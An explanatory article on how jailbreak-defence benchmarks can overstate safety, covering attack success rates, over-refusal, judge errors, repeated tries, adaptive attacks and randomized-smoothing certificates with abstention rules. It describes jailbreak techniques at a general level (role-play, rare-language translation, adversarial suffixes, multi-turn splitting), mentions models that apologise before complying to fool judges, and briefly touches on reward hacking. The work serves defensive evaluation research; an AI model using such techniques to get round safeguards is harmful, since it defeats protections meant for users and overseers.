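# Metric hacking in jailbreak-defence benchmarks: abstention rules and the definition of certified accuracy

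## What does it mean to score a jailbreak defence, and what is metric hacking?

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse requests for things like working malware or instructions to build a bomb. A jailbreak is a prompt written or altered so that the model gives harmful help it would otherwise refuse. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines it almost the same way, as an attack through the prompt meant to get round restrictions on a model's output.

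Some jailbreak attackers ask the model to play a character who has no rules. Others put the request into Morse code or a rarely used language, which safety training may not cover. Others run a program that searches for a string of characters that gets the model to answer when added after the request. *SMOOTHLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model refuses a plain request for bomb-making instructions but complies when a garbled suffix follows the same words.

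In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of jailbreaks on eight publicly downloadable models. They gave each model 264 prompts, first in plain form and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The average share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%.

A jailbreak defence is anything a developer adds to reduce the share of unsafe responses under attack. It may be a filter that checks the prompt before it reaches the model, or one that checks the response before it reaches the user. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) calls these input guards and output guards in its survey of current techniques, which also includes methods that modify the prompt before the model receives it. A developer can also retrain the model, or run it on many altered copies of the prompt and take a vote. According to the *International AI Safety Report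 2026* (2026), developers increasingly stack several of these layers, but attackers still succeed at a high rate.

### Two errors and two scores

A defence can fail by helping with a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. For example, it should answer someone who asks how to kill a frozen process on a laptop, even though the question contains the word "kill".

Researchers usually count the two errors on separate sets of prompts. On harmful prompts they report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that a judge labels as producing harmful help. The judge may be a person, a classifier or another language model. On harmless prompts they report the over-refusal rate, the share that the defended system declines to answer. *DoubtProbe* (2026) reports both rates, using a different judge for each set, and calls the over-refusal rate the "false positive rate". Some collections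 of test prompts, such as XSTest and OR-Bench, consist largely of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, because an overcautious filter is most likely to refuse these by mistake.

Either score is easy to perfect when the other is ignored. A system can avoid all over-refusal by answering everything, or get an ASR of zero by answering nothing. To rule out the second case, Robey and colleagues include "non-conservatism" in their requirements for a defence, noting that never generating any output would be a trivial defence. Maple and colleagues likewise write that "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe".

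In their results, three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than they gave to the plain prompts. This could reflect real robustness, the judge's scoring, or a failure to understand the rewritten prompts. The models might also be reacting to the look of a jailbreak rather than to the harmful request inside it, in which case they might refuse a harmless question written the same way. An ASR cannot distinguish between these explanations, and testing the last one would require harmless prompts in jailbreak form.

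For this reason, *AlcaTRAz* (2026) evaluates safety and usefulness together, and describes Llama Guard, Meta's filter model, as doing best on safety by sacrificing usefulness. *TERM* (2026) plots the two rates against each other, so that readers can see how much usefulness a defence gives up for its low ASR.

### Attacks that failed and attacks that cannot succeed

A low ASR is an empirical result showing that particular attacks, run with a particular amount of effort, mostly failed. How much we can infer about the defence from this depends on how hard the attackers tried. According to NIST, the field has a history of publishing defences that were tested against fairly weak adversaries and then broken by stronger attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested twelve defences, most of which had originally reported near-zero ASRs, and got past most of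 the twelve more than 90% of the time.

A certified result comes with a certificate, which is a proof that a prediction stays the same for every change to an input up to a stated size. For example, if a certificate covers the label "refuse" for a given prompt and changes of up to three words, an attacker can replace any three words of that prompt with any others, using any search method and any amount of computing power, and the label will still be "refuse". The certified radius of a prompt is the largest size of change that the proof covers. Some certificates hold only with high probability, because they rest on random samples.

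The guarantee covers only changes up to the radius, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who rewrites the whole prompt. It also covers only the label's stability, so a filter can meet it by labelling a dangerous request "harmless" and keeping that label under every small change.

A missing certificate, however, does not mean that an attack exists. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) explains that certification is a worst-case guarantee, so its detector may still classify an uncertified input correctly under most changes to that input. Any test set is likely to contain both certified and uncertified inputs. NIST notes that randomized smoothing, the best-known way of producing certificates for large models, typically certifies only a subset of the test inputs. Whoever scores the defence must then decide how to count the uncertified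 ones.

### How a vote can prove something

Smoothing runs a model on many randomly altered copies of an input and takes a majority vote, instead of running the model once. The original model is called the base classifier, and the majority vote is called the smoothed classifier.

Robey and colleagues brought the idea to jailbreaks with SmoothLLM. It randomly changes a percentage of the characters in each copy of the prompt, gets a response to every copy, and checks whether most of the responses are harmful. It then returns one response that agrees with the majority. The method exploits the brittleness of machine-searched suffixes. Changing about a tenth of the characters in a suffix could push the attack's success rate below 1%.

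Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, hide parts of the prompt instead of scrambling them. Each copy of the prompt keeps a random subset of the user's tokens (words or pieces of words) and hides the rest, a technique called randomized ablation.

Suppose a harmful request has six words and the base classifier sees only two of them at a time. There are fifteen possible pairs, so the classifier votes on fifteen copies of the request, each showing a different pair. Suppose thirteen votes are "refuse" and two are "answer".

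Now an attacker replaces one word, which appears in five of the fifteen copies. The other ten copies are unchanged, so their votes stay the same. At worst, all five affected votes were for "refuse" and all five switch, which changes the count from 13–2 to 8–7. "Refuse" still wins whatever the replacement word is, and we can establish this without testing any replacements.

The argument no longer holds with two replaced words, because nine copies contain at least one of them and the worst case is 4–11. The certified radius of this prompt is therefore one word.

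If the original vote had been 12–3, replacing a single word could have changed it to 7–8. The system would still have correctly refused the original prompt by a wide margin, and it might well have refused every altered version too, but its refusal would not have been certified at a radius of one word.

Real prompts are too long for a full count. A thirty-word prompt with half its words showing has more than 155 million possible copies. Cheng and colleagues instead draw 100,000 random copies and use a cautious estimate of how the full vote would go. If the sampled votes are too close to settle a prediction at the chosen confidence level, the procedure abstains.

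### What counts as metric hacking

Cheng and colleagues introduced the phrase "metric hacking" to this setting in the same paper, which appeared in February 2026. They use it once, writing that their framework includes a strict abstention criterion to avoid "the Metric Hacking trap", but they do not define the trap. Their remedies suggest they meant giving a smoothed system credit for predictions its votes cannot support, or for answers that no certificate covers.

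A choice of counting method or test set is metric hacking if it raises a defence's score without reducing what an attacker can obtain or what a harmless user loses.

Suppose a smoothed defence faces 100 harmful prompts. It correctly refuses 60 with a certificate, gives wrong or uncertified answers to 15, and abstains on 25. Its score over all 100 prompts is 60%. If its developers leave out the abstentions, the score rises to 60 out of 75, or 80%. The extra 20 percentage points are metric hacking, because the defence still handles every prompt the same way.

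The system that refuses everything is a slightly different case. Refusing everything does reduce what an attacker can obtain, so it is a bad defence rather than a counting trick. The trick is testing it only on harmful prompts, which leaves harmless users' losses out of the score without reducing them.

The test does not depend on intent. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much ordinary scoring choices can change a score even when nobody is trying to make a product look good. One attack they studied translates harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Across 150 combinations of request and model, its attack success rate was 96.0% when they counted every response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7% when a language model judged whether the response gave a specific and convincing answer. A team that used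 the phrase-matching judge for its undefended model and the language-model judge for its defended one could report a fall of 93 percentage points without having built a defence.

The lower figure is probably much closer to the truth for this attack. When Nguyen and colleagues examined 50 final responses from one of the models, 31 only translated the request back into English. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes that a judge's false positives inflate the ASR by counting failed attacks as successes. Switching to a better judge would correct that error, but it would also raise a defence's score without making attacks any harder, so the test, read literally, would count this correction as metric hacking.

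Applying the test to comparisons solves this problem. If the same judge scores the defended model, the undefended model and every rival, changing the judge alters all their scores, and researchers can credit the defence only with the difference that remains. The change becomes metric hacking when it affects only one side of the comparison and researchers treat the result as an improvement in the defence.

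Metric hacking also differs from reward hacking, which has a much larger literature. In reward hacking, a model finds a way to earn a high reward without doing what the reward's designers wanted. One measure in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), a paper on reward hacking, is the share of known loopholes that the discovered strategies exploit. In metric hacking, the people who design a test or report its results make choices that can raise the score even if the model's outputs stay the same.

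Cheng and colleagues use two rules to avoid the trap they describe. Under the abstention rule, the procedure must abstain rather than guess whenever the votes do not determine a prediction at the chosen confidence level. Under the strict definition of certified accuracy, an input counts as a success only if the prediction is correct and the certificate holds. Abstentions, wrong answers and uncertified answers all stay in the denominator. In the example of the 100 prompts, this gives a certified accuracy of 60%.

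Both rules predate the term "metric hacking", or were at least stated independently of it. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) defines certified accuracy as the fraction of the test set on which predictions are both correct and certified. It lists a separate measure, conditional accuracy, whose denominator contains only the certified inputs, so one system can score very differently on the two measures. *Robust Privacy* (2026), which applies smoothing to the protection of personal data, also makes the case for recording abstentions. An input that fails certification has no radius to report, and leaving it out of the results would overstate the guarantee.

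## How can an attack success rate make a defence look stronger than it is?

An attack success rate is a fraction, and the people who run a test choose what goes into both halves of it. In most jailbreak papers it has this form:

ASR = (harmful requests for which a judge finds harmful help in at least one of up to K responses) ÷ (all harmful requests tested)

K is the number of tries each request gets. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the resulting ASR is a fraction of requests, not of individual responses, so one "attack attempt" may cover a hundred tries at the same request.

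Developers can lower an attack success rate without improving their defence if they change the requests, allow fewer tries, test weaker attacks or use a judge that misses harmful answers. For smoothed defences, whoever runs the test must also decide whether an abstention counts as a failed attack.

### Which requests go into the test

Some test prompts labelled harmful are not harmful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined 160 prompts that another team had written to break the usage policies of large AI companies. Undefended models complied with 31% to 52% of them on the first try, and with 80% to 94% in certain categories, including adult content. One adult-content prompt asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts about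 political activities. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable.

They use this example to question claims about how unsafe the models are, but the same flaw can make a defence look stronger than it is. Suppose 40 of 100 test prompts are actually harmless and the undefended model answers all 40. A filter that blocks those 40 lowers the ASR by 40 percentage points just by refusing harmless questions.

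A test set can also consist of requests that the model would have refused anyway. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested six downloadable models on 100 jailbreak prompts, most of them from public sources. Four of the models refused every prompt with no defence in place. A developer who tested a new defence on one of those four could truthfully report an ASR of 0%, even if the defence did nothing. Readers can catch this only if the developer also reports the ASR without the defence.

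The mix of topics also affects the attack success rate. When Maple and colleagues gave models plain harmful prompts, the share of unsafe responses ranged from 1.56% for violent crimes to 20.31% for sexual content. Under attack, the range narrowed to 14.78% to 22.66%. They disclosed that they had left one category of attack out of their results because they found a problem with how their evaluator handled it. This was reasonable, but their average covers only the remaining attacks.

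### How many tries each request gets

Suppose each try at a request has an independent 5% chance of success. With one try per request, the expected ASR is 5%. With twenty tries, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the expected ASR is about 64%. In general, if each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each attack attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, an attacker with twenty tries has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer who gave attackers twenty tries at the undefended model and one at the defended model could therefore report a fall from 64% to 5% even if the defence had no effect.

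Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which a new attack scored 89% and an older one scored 31%. The comparison used the most promising of 392 responses per request for the new attack, but generated only one response per request for the old one. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance of success per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

Attackers who can repeat a request many times may not need a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a high randomness setting and got an ASR of 83%. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model with about 50 tries, although with a different judge. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar effect at an ordinary randomness setting. None of their judges found a success when they sent each of 50 plain requests to a Llama 2 model once,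 but when they collected 100 responses per request, a language-model judge found a harmful answer for 50% of the requests, and an informal check by hand found one for about 42%.

A one-try ASR also doesn't show how the risk is spread across requests. Suppose two defences are tested on 100 requests. With the first, every request has a 5% chance of a successful attack on each try. The second always blocks 95 of the requests and always fails on the other five. With one try per request, both have an expected ASR of 5%. With twenty tries, the first defence's expected ASR rises to about 64%, while the second's stays at 5%.

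Chouldechova and colleagues saw this pattern in their experiments. As they raised the randomness of a model's output, its one-try ASR stayed near 20% except at the highest settings, but its ASR over 49 tries rose. More requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. Researchers should check for the same effect in randomised defences such as SmoothLLM, because every resubmission of a prompt draws a new set of altered copies.

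Even when both sides of a comparison get the same number of tries, that number affects how good a defence looks. A defence that cuts the chance of success per try from 5% to 2.5% halves the ASR at one try. At twenty tries it lowers the ASR from 64% to 40%, and at a hundred tries from 99% to 92%. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting success against the number of tries, which would show all three results. The realistic number of tries depends on how people access the model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that sending harmful queries to commercial models often led to account suspensions. Someone running a downloaded model has no account to suspend and can keep trying.

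### Who decides that an attack succeeded

When a judge misses harmful help in a response, the ASR falls and the defence looks stronger than it is. False positives, such as counting an empty answer as harmful help, make the attack look stronger instead.

Empty answers were an early concern because many papers relied on phrase-matching judges. In 2024, Souly and colleagues released StrongREJECT, a scoring method motivated by the observation that many apparently successful jailbreaks produced answers with little real content. As Nguyen and colleagues describe it, a refusal scores zero, and any other response gets ratings from 1 to 5 for how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is. Its score is (s + c − 2) ÷ 8, so a response that doesn't refuse but gets the lowest rating on both also scores zero.

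A more accurate judge may still miss as many harmful responses as a cruder one, and these misses make a defence look stronger than it is. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compares a phrase-matching judge with a GPT-4 judge on 100 responses that experts had labelled. The phrase-matching judge wrongly flagged 53.2% of the harmless responses and GPT-4 only 4.8%, but both missed 13.2% of the harmful ones.

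In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested four judges on 596 responses, each labelled by three people, and took the majority label as correct. One judge was the HarmBench classifier, which was trained specifically for this task, and the other three were small general-purpose models given a short grading instruction. Precision is the share of a judge's "harmful" verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of harmful responses that the judge labels harmful. The last column of the table, calculated from Gao's figures, gives the ASR that each judge's verdicts would have produced.

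| Judge | Precision | Recall | Share of responses labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The same responses could give an ASR anywhere from 3% to 53%. The judge with the highest precision, Qwen2.5-7B, missed 83% of the harmful responses, so precision is a poor metric to report on its own.

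Gao recommends multiplying the reported ASR by the judge's precision to remove false alarms. This works well for the HarmBench classifier, lowering the ASR from 53% to 44%. For Qwen2.5-7B, it lowers an ASR that was already far too low, from 8.4% to 7.9%. Gao acknowledges that the correction does not fix low recall. Applying it to a judge that misses most harmful answers would make the defence look even better.

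Gao also tested whether wording alone could change a verdict. Putting one sentence of refusal before an otherwise unchanged harmful answer reversed between 39% and 88% of the correct "harmful" verdicts from the three general-purpose models, but only 0.4% of those from the HarmBench classifier. Two people checked 80 responses whose verdicts had changed under Gao's various alterations and judged all 80 still harmful. A developer could therefore hack the metric by training a model to apologise before it complies, which could lower its ASR sharply while giving attackers the same help.

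Gao's results probably overstate how bad language-model judges are in general. The three models were small, Gao did not tune their instructions, and the HarmBench classifier had an advantage because the test data was built to validate it. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* reports more favourable results. It compares six judging methods on two human-labelled sets, of 400 and 330 responses. Five of the methods used the same 27-billion-parameter model, in a version without the refusals that safety training usually produces, so that it would be less likely to refuse to grade harmful text.

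The best method, JADES, breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the response on each. It agreed with human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. StrongREJECT came second on both, at 89.5% and 93.0%, ahead of the HarmBench classifier. These results are evidence against Gao's advice to prefer a dedicated classifier, at least when the language-model judge is larger and has a structured set of questions to answer. The team that built JADES also built the first set, but JADES also scored highest on the second, which came from the makers of a rival method.

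A judge with high agreement can still make many errors. Only 73 of the 330 responses in the second set were harmful, so a judge that called everything harmless would have been right 78% of the time and reported an ASR of zero. The JailbreakBench judge was right 85.5% of the time. Its published scores imply that it missed 18 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 30 others. These errors partly cancel out, so it would have reported an ASR of 26%, close to the true 22%.

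### Why using the same judge is not always enough

Scoring the defended and undefended models with the same judge prevents the crudest kind of metric hacking, but it works fully only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on both. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula. If a is the true share of successful attacks, then

expected ASR = (share of harmful responses caught × a) + (share of harmless responses wrongly flagged × (1 − a))

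In their example, attacks actually succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the responses from each. Yet the expected ASR based on its judgements is 60% for the first system and 46% for the second. This happens if the judge catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 30% of harmless ones from the first system, but catches 76% and wrongly flags 16% from the second. If the first system were an undefended model and the second were the same model with a defence, the expected ASR would be 14 percentage points lower with the defence, even though the true success rate was unchanged.

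Defences often change how a model writes, so a judge may well make errors at different rates on defended and undefended models. *Know Thy Judge* reports that small changes such as the style of a response can shift a safety judge's measured performance by up to 0.24. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses 6,642 human labels for responses from four models under several attacks, and concludes that judges performed only slightly better than chance on average.

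That last finding applies to hard cases, because the researchers labelled only responses that another judge had classed as harmful. Their sample leaves out the many obvious refusals that judges get right, and it can't be used to measure how much harmful help that first judge missed. The labellers counted a response as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work. A team that cared only about usable instructions would have labelled some responses differently, so part of what looks like judge error is disagreement about what counts as a successful jailbreak.

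### What happened when attackers adapted

Developers can also get a low ASR by testing only attacks that their defence was built to stop. An adaptive attacker knows or learns how a defence works and changes the attack to get round it.

Researchers who study image classifiers learned this earlier. Attackers can make a classifier mislabel a picture by altering it slightly, and many teams published defences against this. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting altered pictures. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner published further attacks on defences that they said gave "a false sense of security". According to Nasr and colleagues, variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke image defences that had appeared at leading conferences.

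Their own retest of twelve language-model defences in October 2025 had a similar outcome. Two defences that rely on special prompting had ASRs as low as 1% against a benchmark's fixed attacks, but more than 95% against an adaptive attack. The ASR for a model trained to resist attack rose from 2% to 96%. The most resistant of four filters let through 71% of adaptive attacks. In a competition with more than 500 participants, people succeeded in every scenario of a selected subset, while an automated attack succeeded in 69% of them.

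Most of the twelve defences address prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email. Only two mainly target jailbreaks. Adaptive attacks succeeded 98% of the time against one of them, which adds a protective instruction to the prompt, and 100% of the time against the other, which retrains the model.

Judge error is unlikely to explain these results, because Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand. But they chose the attack they thought most likely to beat each defence and allowed it a lot of computing power. An ASR of 98% under those conditions means that a determined attacker can nearly always get through, not that 98% of ordinary attempts would succeed. A filter that fails against experts may still stop careless attackers.

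A defence can do poorly even when attackers don't adapt to it. In the August 2026 audit by Pratap and colleagues, the attackers did not know which defence they faced. Their prompts were fluent requests, many built around role-play, whereas most of the six defences had been designed for attacks that contain odd or fragile strings of text. The average ASR was 13.33% with no defence and ranged from 10.66% to 16.00% across the five defences tested on single prompts.

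The sixth defence monitors whole conversations, so the researchers tested it with requests split across four messages. The average ASR was 42.10%. DeepSeek-R1, which had refused every single-message prompt, gave harmful help in 75.7% of these conversations. A developer who tested only single messages would have missed this weakness.

Pratap and colleagues also argue that defences can make models less safe. In 11 of 30 combinations of model and defence, the ASR was higher than with no defence, and the largest rise was from 24% to 38%, for Microsoft's Phi-4 under SmoothLLM. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because random variation between runs or a difference in procedure could explain much of that rise. The audit also tested a filter that flags text with unusual statistics, and Phi-4's ASR fell from 24% to 11% even though the filter flagged nothing. The filter cannot have caused that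 drop, so random variation or a difference in procedure must have. With 100 prompts per model, a developer could easily mistake a lucky run for a working defence.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards with attacks adjusted to each one where possible. Without a safeguard, the attack success rate was 74%. A separate model that screens prompts and responses cut it to 3%, another safeguard cut it to 65%, and the other five made no clear difference. One of those five was a detector that had separated plain harmful prompts from harmless ones well but blocked none of the attacked prompts.

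An adaptive ASR measures a defence only against the particular attacks tried. The 3% figure looks like strong evidence for the screening model because the attacker knew about it, but when Alotaibi and Ahmed switched to a different kind of attack, with a thirtieth of the search effort, the ASR against the same safeguard was 19%. A developer who stops after one adaptive test may therefore overestimate the defence.

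### Why researchers still need the ASR

Certificates cannot replace the ASR, because they do not protect against an attacker who rewrites the whole prompt, for example as a role-play. Pratap and colleagues note that the guarantees for SmoothLLM and a related defence, Erase-and-Check, depend on the attack sitting in a limited part of the prompt that the defence can disrupt or remove. When the harmful meaning runs through the whole prompt, the guarantee does not apply and the result depends on the underlying model. Researchers therefore have to run such prompts and count how many succeed.

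Chouldechova and colleagues also accept ASR comparisons when both numbers accurately measure the same thing. For a defence, this means testing the model with and without it on the same genuinely harmful requests, with the same number of tries, and checking the judge's error rates separately on each system's responses.

Even a carefully measured ASR is better evidence that a defence is weak than that it is strong. If a person confirms that a response contains harmful help, a working jailbreak exists, regardless of the rest of the test. A filter could have a valid certificate for every three-word change to a request and still let through 30% of role-play versions of it, which its developers would discover only by attacking it.

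## How does a certificate procedure decide when to abstain?

A smoothed defence usually has to estimate the full vote over all possible copies from a random sample. If "refuse" gets 60 of 100 sampled votes, it probably leads in the full vote too, but a certificate requires stronger evidence. The procedure therefore needs a rule for how big the lead must be before it answers.

The standard rule for abstaining comes from research on images. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) made copies of a picture by adding random noise to every pixel, and had a neural network label each copy. Their procedure, CERTIFY, uses those labels to decide whether to return a certified prediction or abstain. Procedures for text alter the copies differently and need a different formula for the certified radius, but they can use the same test for abstaining.

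### The steps of CERTIFY

With the sample sizes that Cohen and colleagues normally used, CERTIFY works as follows:

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of the input and take the most common label as a guess at the winner.
2. Set those votes aside, draw 100,000 new noisy copies, and count how many of them get the guessed label.
3. Use that count to compute a lower bound, L, on the share of all possible noisy copies that would get the guessed label.
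4. If L is 1/2 or less, abstain.
5. If L is more than 1/2, return the guessed label and a certified radius.

The procedure tests whether L exceeds 1/2, because a label with more than half of the full vote wins however the other votes are divided.

L is a Clopper–Pearson bound, a statistical tool from 1934. Suppose k of the n new copies get the guessed label. If the label's true share were very low, getting k or more votes would be an extraordinary fluke. L is the share at which the probability of that fluke is exactly α, a small number that the researcher chooses in advance:

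P(at least k votes out of n, if the true share is L) = α

Cohen and colleagues set α to 0.001, and the procedure has changed little since. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), on protecting the digital fingerprints used to recognise known images, also draws one sample for the guess and another for the bound. Its bound is the same, written as the α-quantile of a Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution.

### How many votes are enough

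L is above 1/2 when there is less than a 0.1% chance that a tied full vote would produce a count of at least k. With 100 copies, if the full vote is tied, a particular label gets at least 65 votes about 0.18% of the time and at least 66 votes about 0.09% of the time, so the guessed label needs at least 66 votes.

This table repeats the calculation for larger samples. The last column gives the largest radius CERTIFY could return if every copy got the same label, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

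| Copies in the second sample | Votes needed to avoid abstaining | As a share | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66 | 66% | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 550 | 55% | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | about 5,155 | 51.6% | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | about 50,490 | 50.5% | 3.81σ |

An input with 60 of 100 votes has a lower bound of only about 0.44, so CERTIFY abstains, although a plain majority vote would have answered. If the same input got 60,000 of 100,000 votes, its lower bound would be about 0.595 and CERTIFY would return a certificate.

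An abstention can therefore reflect a small sample rather than a weak classifier. *Robust Privacy* notes that more inputs pass the threshold when the sample is larger. In one of its experiments, raising the sample from 1,000 to 5,000 copies increased accuracy from 81.95% to 84.21% with the same classifier and noise.

A procedure that can count the full vote doesn't need this safety margin. For the six-word request earlier, the certificate held even with a worst case of 8–7, because there were only fifteen copies and the procedure ran the classifier on all of them. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) uses this approach for images. One version of its defence needs only 32 runs of the classifier for each small picture, so it can count every vote and, unlike other methods, loses no certified accuracy to estimation error.

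### Why the guess needs its own sample

The Clopper–Pearson bound assumes that the researcher picked the label before seeing the count. Using the same sample to pick the leading label and compute its bound would take less computation, but it violates this assumption. The label may be leading by luck, and the same luck then raises its bound.

Suppose an input's full vote is an exact tie between "refuse" and "answer", so any certificate for it would be false. If CERTIFY has already chosen "refuse", a new sample of 100 copies gives "refuse" 66 or more votes about 0.09% of the time. If it instead picks whichever label is ahead in those 100 votes, either label can reach 66, and the chance of a false certificate doubles to about 0.18%, above the 0.1% limit set by α.

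In *Regularized Training and Tight Certification for Randomized Smoothed Classifier with Provable Robustness*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2020) make the same criticism of an earlier method that computed bounds for all the labels at once. They argue that such bounds can't support a rigorous certificate unless the researcher already knows the top label.

A wrong guess in the first step is fairly harmless. The guessed label then usually has less than half of the full vote, so its lower bound almost always falls below 1/2 and CERTIFY abstains. For example, if "refuse" has 52% of the full vote, the first 100 copies will point to "answer" about a third of the time, and CERTIFY will then abstain. With the right guess, 100,000 votes would have been enough to certify "refuse", but only with a radius of about 0.04σ.

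### From votes to a radius

When L is above 1/2, CERTIFY returns the radius

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(L)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. It converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. If σ is 0.25 and L is 0.9, Φ⁻¹(L) is about 1.28 and the certified radius is 0.25 × 1.28, or 0.32. The radius is a distance, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. Cohen and colleagues explain that a distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by its full range of 255, or a thousand pixels by 8 each.

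The formula comes from asking how much damage an attacker could do with a change of size d. Changing the picture also shifts all of its noisy copies by the same amount. Cohen and colleagues proved that, among all the base classifiers that could have produced the observed votes, the worst one has a flat boundary directly across the attacker's path. For that classifier, a label's share falls from p to

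Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

This probability stays above 1/2 as long as d is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p). CERTIFY uses L in place of the unknown p. The proof doesn't depend on how the base classifier works, so it also applies to very large networks.

CERTIFY also pessimistically treats all the remaining votes as if they belonged to a single rival label. Feng and colleagues proposed a variant, T-CERTIFY, that puts a separate upper bound on the runner-up's share. For example, if the winner has at least 60% and the runner-up at most 20%, the certified radius rises from 0.25σ to 0.55σ. T-CERTIFY still abstains when the winner's lower bound is 1/2 or less. It doesn't help a filter with only two labels, such as "refuse" and "answer", because the runner-up then gets all the other votes.

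The radius has a ceiling even when every copy gets the same label. With n unanimous votes, L is α^(1/n). At α = 0.001 and n = 100,000, L is about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.81σ. Cohen and colleagues write that a radius of 4σ would require about 100,000 copies, but their formula gives about 218,000.

This ceiling explains a sudden drop in their results. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, their classifier with σ = 0.25 has a certified accuracy of 25% at radius 0.75 and 0% at radius 1.0. Its ceiling is about 0.95, so CERTIFY could not have certified any input at 1.0, however robust the classifier was. More noise raises the ceiling but makes the pictures harder to label. With σ = 1.0, certified accuracy at radius 1.0 is 22%, but accuracy on unaltered pictures falls from 77% to 47%.

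### What alpha promises

A certificate is false if the smoothed classifier's prediction changes anywhere within the radius that CERTIFY returned. For any one input, the chance of a false certificate is at most α. With α = 0.001, CERTIFY returns on average at most one false certificate per thousand runs, or 0.5 over the 500 ImageNet photographs that Cohen and colleagues tested. The chance of at least one false certificate among those 500 could still be as high as 39%.

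The limit α applies to all runs of CERTIFY, including those that abstain, so the share of certificates that are false can be much higher than α. If a defence is so weak that CERTIFY abstains on 990 of 1,000 inputs and certifies ten, one false certificate would be consistent with α = 0.001 but would make up a tenth of all the certificates. Readers can only spot this problem if the developer reports the abstentions.

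The limit also assumes that the researcher runs CERTIFY once per input, with a sample size chosen in advance. A developer could instead rerun it on every abstention until it returned a certificate. For an input whose full vote is tied, each run has about a 0.1% chance of producing a false certificate, so a hundred runs have a nearly 10% chance of producing at least one. If the developer still reported α = 0.001, this would be metric hacking, because the certified accuracy could rise without any change to the defence.

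Some certificates depend on several bounds, which must then share one α. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (2022) uses three bounds for some of its certificates and applies a standard statistical correction so that all three hold together with probability 1 − α. Readers should check the reported confidence level, because the paper gives α as 0.01 but mistakenly states that each certificate holds with probability 99.9%, when an α of 0.01 guarantees only 99%.

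### Why the reported accuracy is approximate

Researchers can't observe certified accuracy directly, because it depends on the full vote. They can only count the inputs for which CERTIFY returned the correct label and a large enough radius, and a few of those certificates may be false. Cohen and colleagues therefore call their figure "approximate certified accuracy".

An appendix to their paper shows how to turn it into a true lower bound. Any input that does not deserve to count has at most a probability α of being counted by mistake. The number of such mistakes is therefore unlikely to be much higher than α times the number of inputs, and the researcher can subtract a cautious estimate of it. If A is the approximate certified accuracy, m is the number of test inputs, and ρ is the chance of error that the researcher will accept for the final figure, then with probability at least 1 − ρ

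true certified accuracy ≥ [A − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ) / m) − ln(1/ρ) / (3m)] ÷ (1 − α)

For example, Cohen and colleagues report an approximate certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at radius 0.5. With 500 images and both α and ρ at 0.001, the formula gives a lower bound of 48.0%. They describe the difference as negligible and leave the correction out of their main results.

Cohen and colleagues left out the correction, which seems reasonable at α = 0.001, but the correction grows quickly with α. At α = 0.01, the same 49% would become 46.3%. The formula also covers only the 500 pictures in the test. If they are a random sample of a larger set, the usual margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way, much larger than the omitted correction.

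### Answering without a radius

Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture with CERTIFY. For everyday use they offer a faster procedure, PREDICT, which returns a label but no radius and took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies.

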